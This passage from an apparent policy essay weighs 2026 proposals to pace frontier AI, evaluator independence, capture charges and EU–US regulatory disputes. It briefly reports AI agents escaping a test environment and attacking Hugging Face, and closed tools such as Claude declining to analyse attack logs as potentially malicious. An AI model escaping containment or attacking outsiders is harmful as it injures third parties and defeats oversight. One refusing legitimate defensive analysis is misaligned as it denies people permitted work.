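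Of these ideas, embedded evaluators have been put into practice the most. Ordinary outside testers see how a finished model behaves in tests. Embedded evaluators would also see how the company trains the model and whether its engineers follow their stated procedures. Amodei wants them to "check at the level of nuts and bolts". Such checks would also help with the failures that Mensch calls negligence.

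Anthropic now works with METR, a Berkeley non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and with CAISSI and Britain's AI security institute. In the autumn METR's researchers reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed much of the acceleration to AI itself, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

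That finding was awkward for a company calling for slower progress, so METR evidently had some freedom to publish. But Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic withheld much of the underlying evidence for commercial reasons. The public therefore can't fully check how METR reached its conclusion.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety in the newsletter thezvi, thinks the employee-like access that was promised has fallen somewhat short in practice. He doesn't accuse the companies of bad faith. Even a company with no misconduct to hide has to protect its intellectual property, which makes outside access expensive and annoying.

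Amodei models this on banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. In the United States those supervisors answer to public authorities, and a bank can't replace one it dislikes. METR is in a much weaker position because it came to Anthropic by invitation. The November proposal is closer to banking because the evaluators would come from the government or from government-licensed private organisations.

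Licensing determines who may do the work, but someone would still have to assign and pay the evaluators. If each company chose and paid its own, evaluators would have a reason to be lenient in order to keep the work, a familiar problem with financial auditors. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on all the companies.

Hot Air objects that the available evaluators come from the same AI safety movement as Anthropic and so are separate from it only in law. This objection doesn't depend on the paper's more personal allegations, which add little to it. Few people outside the frontier companies know how to evaluate these systems, and many of those who do share a view of the danger. That view seems more likely to make them strict with every company than lenient towards Anthropic, and the METR report suggests that they weren't lenient. A firm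 that considers the danger exaggerated might well see such strictness as bias. Government evaluators would reduce the problem, if the government could recruit enough of them.

### State laws, liability and China

Anthropic's position on pre-emption, the displacement of state laws by federal law, has changed more than once. In 2025 it preferred federal rules to a "patchwork" of state ones but supported SB 53 because Washington was too slow. In June 2026 Quartz reported that the company wanted state rules to stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas.

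In October, a draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden state laws became public, according to TechCrunch's account in Diario TI. The draft might fit the June position, which allowed pre-emption in exchange for a strong enough federal law, but it is hard to reconcile with the November one.

Amodei also wants to keep existing liability law. Companies would still have to pay for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had followed every new rule. This counts somewhat in his favour, because a company looking mainly for protection would want compliance to shield it from lawsuits.

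The most common American objection to these proposals is that China would catch up while American companies waited. Amodei answers with export controls. He wants to stop shipments of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China and to end Chinese companies' remote access to data centres abroad. He also wants better protection for model weights and stricter measures against distillation, training one model on another's answers, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He thinks these measures would preserve the American lead, which would give American companies room to be careful.

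The two halves of the plan therefore depend on each other. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. American developers could wait 90 days once and stay ahead, but waiting after every new model might erase the lead unless the export controls also slowed Chinese developers. Hot Air argues that the lead is already almost gone, citing an index on which Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A single index is weak evidence, but if Hot Air is right, pacing in the United States would put the American lead at greater risk than Amodei allows.

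The Chinese government has shown little enthusiasm for Amodei's approach. A foreign ministry spokesman responded to the September essay by warning against "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei proposes to ask China for cooperation on safety while trying to deny it chips, which must be difficult.

In June he proposed that allied democracies form a coalition to share chips freely with one another and coordinate their safety rules. Washington's cut-off of foreign nationals that same month gave Europeans some reason to question how the sharing would work.

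### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

OpenAI reached its position a little later. Altman posted on 14 September that AI progress could go very badly if people lost control of the future to AI, or if power ended up with one person or company. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for developers to agree on common measures of progress and on the improvements in monitoring they would need before each new threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) treats the statement of 30 November as a continuation of Altman's post.

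The November statement contains two principles. The first requires developers to show they have adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold, which is close to Amodei's pacing rule. The second limits how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. OpenAI would apply this limit even to a perfectly aligned system, on the grounds that people may be unable to control something they can't understand. The limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved.

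OpenAI goes further than Anthropic on capability limits. Amodei's rules would let a company make its models as capable as it liked if its safeguards kept up, whereas OpenAI thinks society may have to set a limit anyway. According to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, Altman wrote that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about" because he loves technological acceleration.

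OpenAI's proposal is much weaker on enforcement. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) says that OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. Amodei names an agency and would give it blocking power. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes his proposals as more detailed and explicit than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

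OpenAI does offer a way to measure capability, which Amodei's outline lacks. It wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the actual next words of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4 on them, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, which tends to go with greater general ability.

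Amodei welcomed the idea as a step towards a common measure. Pachocki concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their figures, presumably because they test on different texts and divide the text into different units. He also concedes that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much better at hard problems while its score barely changed. OpenAI computes its published figures with internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's limit also requires a comparison with people, and it is unclear how anyone would derive one from perplexity.

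### Replies to the charge of self-interest

In the November essay, Amodei answers the entrenchment charge by denying that Anthropic ever meant to hold back smaller companies. He says the regulation it has supported "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". A rule that exempts small developers can't do them much harm, so this is a good reply if the threshold for exemption is set at the right level.

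Hot Air's article includes an opponent's claim that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 FLOP, whereas the California and New York laws use 10^26 and today's leading models need about 10^27. If the claim is correct, the definition would probably cover Mistral Large 4, which took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about a fiftieth of the compute of the leading models.

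In the September essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He means that a careful company should not lose its place to a careless one. To Mensch, who is trying to take that place, the same sentence describes the entrenchment he complains about. Both readings seem fair, at least for rules that also restrict companies trying to catch up.

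OpenAI makes much the same argument, presenting shared standards as protection for more careful companies. It says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. It also says it wants many companies to succeed.

Amodei's broader defence is what he calls the "Race to the Top", in which a company that behaves well puts pressure on its competitors to do the same. In his example, when people accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take an interest in it. Amodei concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

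Amodei observed in June that many people in the industry regard public anxiety about AI as a public relations problem that calls for "better marketing". He rejects this view because he thinks people are right to worry. But the fact that many hold it is some evidence against Mensch's charge of fear marketing, since it suggests that many AI companies expect alarm to hurt their business.

Amodei wants binding rules for AI companies, including his own, because a single company that broke its promises could endanger the public. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

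### Critics who want stronger rules

Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability but doubts that the other rules would have much force. He thinks a company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without being candid. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, alongside it. He thinks this shows that a company will submit one document for the law and use a different one "for real" if it has to. He also notes that the major laboratories already test their models and let outsiders test them, so requiring this would change little unless failing a test had consequences. Amodei would answer that the agency would have the power to block, but the force of that power depends on the standard the agency applies, which nobody has written yet.

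Mowshowitz's deeper objection is to Amodei's confidence. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might get ahead and partly because he believes AI can be built safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei is confident, or of how he would discover that he was wrong. He would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. Such a pause would remove the worry about China, so the answer would help show how much Amodei's opposition depends on his confidence in the technology.

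Some members of Congress want to go much further. Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, responded to the November essay by writing, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." He was promoting a bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

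## The American case against safety regulation, at home and in Brussels

David Sacks, then the White House's "czar" (chief adviser) for AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, four months before Mensch spoke of "distraction tactics" in New Delhi. The entrenchment charge is therefore at least as American as European. Von der Leyen sides with Amodei on pacing, while some of the most powerful people in Washington and Silicon Valley agree with much of what Mensch says.

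### Sacks and the "DMV for AI"

Sacks, a venture capitalist, left the czar's post in March 2026. At first he complained mostly of exaggeration. On the All-In podcast in May 2025, he called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries, but said Anthropic was hyping them beyond the evidence and had "an agenda". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account, traces his later remarks.

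In October he wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* traces the dispute to SB 53, a California law that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support publicly. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry.

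Anthropic's isolation is some evidence against Sacks. If the law had protected incumbents in general, OpenAI should have wanted it too, but OpenAI said it could "live with it" only after the law passed. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Even if they are sincere, their proposals might still help Anthropic.

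By August 2026 Sacks was talking more about the effects of regulation. He called Amodei's plan for federal oversight a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, which Americans associate with long queues. He said that models would line up for testing, and that the agencies that approve drugs and aircraft take years. A driving test takes an afternoon, so the two comparisons imply very different delays. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. But a restaurant doesn't need an inspector's approval for each new dish, so his example is weak evidence about a system that holds up every new model.

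Sacks responded to the September essay in a post on 13 September, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints. "People may be surprised by my response: go ahead," he wrote. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. He objected to what they wanted along with the slowdown: an antitrust waiver, an approval process that would override product liability, and evaluators to police competitors who were not at the frontier. He added that fear of lawsuits and customers' demand for predictable models already gave both companies commercial reasons to slow down.

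Sacks wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic would earn goodwill if they slowed down without conditions, and that otherwise he would treat the proposal as a bid for regulatory capture. This test is useful because it can be applied without knowing Amodei's motives. OpenAI has since cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic has delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Neither had received the law or the waiver. By Sacks's standard that should count in their favour, though a six-week delay is a modest sacrifice.

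His preferred alternative, liability, has an advantage for small companies. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative column, explains that an audit costs about the same whatever a company's size, whereas liability grows with the harm its product does, so a start-up that harms nobody pays nothing.

But product liability applies to products, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased model. Other laws, such as those on negligence and computer intrusion, might cover that case. These laws still apply mainly after harm has occurred, and a company that caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage might be unable to pay for it. Amodei's November proposal would keep existing liability law, so the complaint that he wants approval to replace it no longer holds.

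Sacks's argument is stronger when he questions the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. The second tie seems more troubling because the company under evaluation pays the evaluator directly. Both ties strengthen the case for letting a regulator assign and pay the evaluators.

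In November, after the Democrats had won control of Congress, Sacks added an argument about free speech. He predicted a federal AI department that would block models until developers dealt with its concerns about "disinformation", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). The department is a realistic prospect, since Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, campaigned for an agency with the power to block releases and order shutdowns, but the censorship is Sacks's own forecast. Some senior Republicans evidently don't share that forecast, because the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and Ted Cruz were negotiating with a Democrat on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models.

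### Michael, Huang and Zuckerberg

Constantin reports that Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, believes a "coordinated campaign" is spreading fear of AI. In September Michael responded to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Michael called such predictions a "doom loop" and said that the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with the government could reduce the dangers.

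Michael wants the armed forces to adopt AI quickly, and he insists on software that they can use "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". He helped lead talks with Anthropic over the limits that the company wanted on military use of Claude. The talks failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company.

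Emil Michael is much less opposed to government control than his talk of free markets suggests. In October he vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The administration had already used such powers in June to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, and Sacks had defended the move. Anthropic says it got about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics. The blocking power Amodei proposes would at least come with tests and a defined procedure.

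Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, argues that safety is an engineering problem. He says companies should focus on testing and verification, and governments should apply existing laws before writing new ones. He told CBS there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. He concludes that the people spreading fear must have hidden motives, then says he doesn't know what they are (Hong 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). His charge is weakly supported, because he infers these motives only from finding the warnings senseless.

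Huang also says the AI companies want relief from existing laws. He is partly right, because Amodei has raised the need for government help with antitrust law.

Nvidia has an obvious interest in a fast-growing AI industry because it sells the processors. Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* points out that it also holds stakes in many AI companies and recently agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip sales to China, which would deprive Nvidia of customers.

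Huang's view of pacing seems less settled than his "0%" suggests. At the All-In Summit on 14 September he said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasts this with his later advice to CBS that the industry should go as fast as it can "irrespective of anyone else". He also told CBS that companies should never ship unsafe products. These statements are consistent if he means each company should decide for itself when to stop.

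That is roughly Mark Zuckerberg's position. He wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking other laboratories to wait. He also supports independent evaluators and wants laboratories to devote most of their computing power to products for people instead of a race towards recursive self-improvement, according to *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026). He thinks users will avoid agents that ignore instructions and that liability will punish the companies behind them. Customers can do much less about harm to outsiders, such as Hugging Face in July.

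Zuckerberg's larger objection is to concentrated power. In an essay of 10 August, he called it "inherently problematic" to believe AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power could make it safe. He wants many competing AI systems to check one another, and he promised to publish the weights of more models.

This philosophy suits a company trying to catch up, because free models put pressure on Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices. Griffin and Wagner note in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* that Meta itself has shifted towards closed models that it can charge for. Meta also fits poorly with the theory that audits would crush competitors, since it made more than $60 billion in profit last year and could easily pay for them. Limits on open weights would threaten it more than audits would.

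### The argument from competition with China

President Trump made the argument in September: "Whoever wins AI, WINS." He said the United States was ahead of China and he would keep it there. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Zuckerberg made the point more mildly in his August essay, warning that slowing American development unnecessarily could weaken the lead over China, as Sunnetci (2026) reports in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power*.

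People who argue this way assume that the American lead is so small that a safety rule could use it up. Sacks said in August that "China's gonna win" if the government tests models before release. A month later he described Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly and cited their claim that their lead was widening. Both statements can be true only if the tests would take a very long time. It is also odd to fear that a mandatory delay would help China while telling the two leading companies to slow down voluntarily, which would use up the same lead.

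Some evidence suggests that the lead is small. In July, Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3 ranked first on the testing platform Arena for front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), according to The Western Journal's *Pentagon Official Calls Ex-White House AI Architect 'Village Idiot'*. But front-end coding is only one skill. Tom's Hardware found that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. However, OpenRouter ranks models by how much text they generate, which favours cheap ones, so its list is better evidence about price than capability.

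The design of a rule matters as much as the size of the lead. Suppose that American companies are nine months ahead, the middle of Amodei's range, and that a review adds three months before each release. If a company can train its next model during the review, every release simply comes three months late. The lead falls to six months and stays there. If the company has to wait for approval before it starts the next model, the delays add up, and after three models the lead is gone:

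9 − (3 × 3) = 0 months.

If reviews took years, as Sacks fears, the first model's review would erase the lead. Giving the regulator a firm deadline would answer much of his objection.

The argument also assumes that China would carry on regardless, and Beijing's dismissive reaction to the September essay supports this. Kahn answers that China already has stricter rules than the United States on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content. These rules show that the Chinese government will restrict its own companies when it sees a reason to, but they hardly slow the training of a frontier model.

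Trump says American restraint would benefit China, but the state-run Global Times called the demand for a slowdown a way to "contain" Chinese development. Trump may be referring to a slowdown alone, and the newspaper to Amodei's combination of pacing and chip controls.

Kahn also notes that the United States won the Cold War despite strict rules on nuclear material. He says the government could exempt models built for national security, but thinks this would probably be unwise. An exemption might satisfy the Pentagon, but Trump cares at least as much about economic growth.

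Kiến Thức's *Jensen Huang nói AI đã bước vào kỷ nguyên siêu trí tuệ* reports Huang's view that the race depends partly on how well each country gets AI into its companies, schools, laboratories and factories. This is close to von der Leyen's argument about the printing press. If he is right, delaying the most capable model by a few months would matter less than Trump and Sacks suggest, though Huang himself opposes a slowdown.

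In July, during the quarrel over the Chinese model Kimi K3, Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive and former White House adviser, suggested that the government should discourage American companies from using Chinese models. Sacks responded that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open source competition". He was defending Americans' freedom to use Chinese AI, though he warns that regulation will hand victory to China. That position makes sense as a defence of competition, but it is harder to reconcile with a plan to beat China.

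Open models also have a safety use. The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres* reports that after the July attack, Hugging Face analysed its attack logs with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because closed tools such as Claude treated the logs as potentially malicious.

### Washington's quarrel with Brussels

Vice-President JD Vance made the American case against safety regulation at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and said he wanted American AI to remain the world's standard. He also advised governments to be suspicious when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, and to consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's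 declaration.

In the same speech Vance attacked the EU's platform and privacy laws, and American officials have often run these complaints together since. They concern different laws:

- The AI Act regulates AI systems and models. The American complaint is that it burdens developers. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice, the voluntary document that helps developers comply with the Act.
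- The Digital Services Act regulates how online platforms deal with illegal content, advertising and risks to users. American officials call it censorship. In December 2025 the Commission fined Musk's social network X €120 million for breaches of its transparency rules. Later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner associated with the law, and four European campaigners from the United States.
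- The Digital Markets Act and ordinary competition law restrain companies with great market power. Washington says they single out American firms. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business in September 2025, Trump threatened a trade investigation.

Only the first of these complaints is about AI safety, so most of the dispute would remain if the EU repealed the AI Act. American anger about the fine on X is weak evidence of whether the AI Act is too strict.

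But American retaliation over digital taxes and platform rules could also hurt European AI developers. Ten days after Vance's speech, Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations. In August 2025, he threatened countries that had digital taxes or platform rules with tariffs and limits on exports of American chips, which European AI developers depend on. That December, the US trade representative warned of fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral among the possible targets.

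On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including by fines. A fine on an American developer would test how far Washington would take its opposition. The administration would have its usual reason to defend any American company from Brussels, but the Pentagon might be reluctant to help Anthropic.

Europe has adopted much of what Sacks recommends as an alternative. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that from 9 December EU law treats standalone software as a product under strict liability. Claimants must show that the software was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position would need to rely on other law. The EU also has the AI Act, whereas Sacks wants liability to make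 an approval process unnecessary.

### Agreement and conflict with Mistral

Mensch and the American critics both reject a general slowdown, distrust the leading companies' motives and consider concentration a greater danger than AI escaping human control. Sacks wrote that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize", which is close to Mensch's view. Zuckerberg's and Mensch's companies both publish model weights, and the two men present this as a check on the leading companies.

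They disagree about who should lead. Stanley speaks of "maintaining U.S. dominance", and Trump wants to stay ahead of "everyone else" as well as China. Mensch objects to American dominance, even if several American companies share it. Strong competition among Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google would answer Sacks's objection to a cartel, but European hospitals and armies would still depend on suppliers that Washington can order to cut them off. Michael's threat to use export controls makes that risk more credible, which helps Mistral sell its models.

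Their remedies conflict too. Sacks wants less government involvement in AI, whereas Mensch wants European governments to stimulate demand for European models. If those governments do so by favouring local suppliers, American companies will lose sales, and an administration that already threatens tariffs over digital rules would probably object to that too.

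## The case for public oversight over company promises

Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, objects to the pacing plan because the companies would run it. He says they would define what counts as dangerous, choose their own inspectors and ask for an exemption from competition law. The same objection would apply to a group of European laboratories with those powers. Other academics, campaigners and officials also distrust promises from both sides and want public authorities to make the decisions.

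Kersting's objection applies more to Amodei's September essay than to his November one, in which he proposes leaving the thresholds and testing to public or publicly licensed bodies. If Congress ever passes such a law, it would answer much of the complaint about definitions and inspectors, but until then the companies still decide on thresholds and testing.

### Agreements between competitors

The complaint about competition law is harder to answer. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a joint slowdown could look like an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which may be illegal under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. An existing law that protects joint research would cover only part of such a slowdown. The EU has a similar ban, but Huijts thinks in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that carefully structured talks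 on common safety standards may be lawful there, provided they don't stop other companies from entering the market or growing.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues for loosening American antitrust rules. He says that fear of antitrust action may deter laboratories from testing models together or sharing information about dangers, even when this would clearly help the public. But exemptions have a poor reputation among antitrust enforcers. An official at the US Department of Justice recalled a federal commission's 2007 conclusion that consumers and the economy generally bear the harm when an exemption relieves firms of competitive pressure.

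Whether an agreement between companies harms customers depends largely on what they agree to do. Customers lose nothing if the companies share a method for detecting agents that escape from tests. But if the companies agree to hold back better models for six months, customers go without those models for that time, and the companies are spared the expense of competing. A public rule would mostly avoid this problem, because companies that obey a regulator's limit on the pace of development don't need to agree on one among themselves. Kersting's objection is therefore a reason for the state to set the pace, but it doesn't settle whether the pace should be slower.

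### Sincere and useful beliefs

Max von Thun directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he says that many of the AI companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held". He also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending huge sums and seeking money from stock-market investors, yet have few lasting advantages over cheaper rivals. The article cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones in September.

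Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told the same publication that the timing of the call for pacing was "very suspicious", since Chinese models were undercutting American prices. But she too believes the companies have real safety concerns. The timing is weak evidence of a competitive motive, because Amodei's essay also appeared two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

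Von Thun concludes that governments should not let the companies form a "safety cartel". He prefers legal duties like those in the AI Act, along with competition rules and requirements that make it easier for customers to switch suppliers. He also opposes shutting Chinese AI products out of the market completely.

### Why motive does not settle the question

If a company gains from a warning, that is a reason to give its word less weight. It is not a reason to think the warning false. Probability theory makes the difference clear:

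new odds of danger = old odds × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not).

Suppose someone puts the chance of a serious danger at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and then hears Anthropic warn about it. If Anthropic would have warned whether or not the danger was real, the chance stays at 20%. If Anthropic is twice as likely to warn when the danger is real, the odds become 1 to 2, or about 33%. The chance would fall below 20% only if Anthropic were more likely to warn about an imaginary danger than a real one, which is hard to believe even of a very cynical company.

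The same reasoning applies to Mensch. If he would call AI "still software" whatever the facts, his saying so isn't evidence either way about how dangerous AI is.

*The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), published in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, distinguishes Amodei's promise to admit evaluators from his demands that governments restrain everyone. The promise costs Anthropic money and reduces its confidentiality, so it is some evidence that he means what he says, while the demands would restrain his competitors too. The distinction is useful, but people also make sacrifices for beliefs that turn out to be mistaken.

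The article also makes an argument that readers can judge without knowing about Amodei's finances or anyone's motives. It questions whether stopping an agent from leaving a badly configured test environment requires a global agreement on the pace of technology, and instead favors certified containment, quick incident reports and full liability for negligent releases. As with Mensch's similar argument, the open question is whether containment can keep up with the models.

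### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle described how groups with moral and commercial motives can support the same rule without working together. His example was the laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on religious grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the laws kept because their lawful competitors had to close for the day.

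Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies this to Amodei, with the difference that here the preacher and the bootlegger are the same person. Anthropic accepts a burden, then asks the state to impose it on competitors who had not chosen it. The same could be said of Mensch, who preaches independence and sells it. On Yandle's model, the roles change with the policy:

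| Policy | The moral case ("Baptists") | Who could profit ("bootleggers") |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing and pacing | Safety researchers and von der Leyen, who fear loss of control or large-scale hacking | Anthropic and OpenAI, if the rules burden companies that are catching up more heavily |
| Preference for European models | Politicians who fear that a foreign government could cut off essential services | Mistral |
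| Limits on Chinese open-weight models | Officials worried about national security | Anthropic and OpenAI, and probably Mistral, which has lost at least one customer to Chinese models |
| No new safety law | Sacks and others who fear censorship or a Chinese victory | Nvidia and Meta |

The European Commission is harder to fit into Yandle's story. It would be the legislature that both groups try to persuade, but a fund it set up has also invested in Mistral, so moving a decision from a company to a public authority doesn't always remove the commercial interest.

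Il Foglio cites the $5.3 billion that organisations reported spending on US federal lobbying in 2025 and concludes that companies "clearly" aren't paying for fewer rules. That goes too far, since some of the money pays for fighting rules or seeking tax breaks. Yandle's model can explain why a rule attracts support, but it can't show whether the rule works. Sunday closing might have reduced drunkenness even though bootleggers liked it. The model is most useful for examining a proposal's details, such as who is exempt, because bootleggers care about those details more than Baptists do.

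### The Commission and the Parliament

On 14 September Thomas Regnier, the Commission's technology spokesman, responded to Amodei by saying that companies had to comply with EU law and prove their services were safe. He didn't call for a slowdown, and said the Commission favoured innovation that followed the rules. He knew of no approach from Anthropic about pacing and said the Commission wouldn't hold such bilateral talks anyway. Two days later von der Leyen invited the leading laboratories to a meeting. The Commission's attitude had plainly become warmer, although a meeting with several companies isn't a bilateral talk.

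Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, thinks competition is now so fierce that companies may release products they haven't tested enough. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she predicts that countries which reject regulation will soon return to it, because without it they will risk very serious incidents. She also wants Europe to develop its own foundation models faster. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that she promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance. Finland and Norway are leading a call for an international AI safety monitor. Twenty more countries have signed it, and the EU backs it.

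Members of the European Parliament disagree about how much Europe can do. According to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), sceptics responded to von der Leyen's speech by pointing out that most leading developers are outside Europe. The AI Act covers models on sale in the EU wherever they come from, so the developers' location matters more for a model that a company tests privately in California, which Huijts thinks generally falls outside the Act.

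In October MEPs argued about who should pay when AI causes harm. In 2022 the Commission had proposed AI liability rules that would have made it easier for injured people to prove fault, but it dropped them in 2025. 72news.ru's *В Европарламенте поссорились из-за правил ответственности для создателей ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of a Politico report, says that Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-chair of the centre-left group, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Centre-left and Green members wanted a new law to deal with AI hacking, while the centre-right wanted less bureaucracy and more private investment. Commissioner Jozef Síkela replied that governments and MEPs had failed to agree on the original proposal. Parliament therefore shares responsibility for the lack of rules.

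On 12 November MEPs voted by 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a non-binding resolution mainly about AI in democracy and public administration. The resolution also calls for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. It proposes an "AI observatory" to help Parliament's committees assess the technology, provided the observatory adds nothing to the budget.

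### The case for a moratorium

David Krueger, who teaches machine learning at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that "regulation is not enough" and called for an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier AI development". He believes what AI companies are doing could kill everyone. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that publishes Uuk's newsletter, organised a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

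Krueger's demand applies to both Anthropic and Mistral, because both would go on building more powerful models. Anthropic would do so more slowly, while Mistral would contain its agents better but train larger models to catch up with the Americans. Krueger thinks nobody should build such models, so he would also object to a European laboratory at the frontier.

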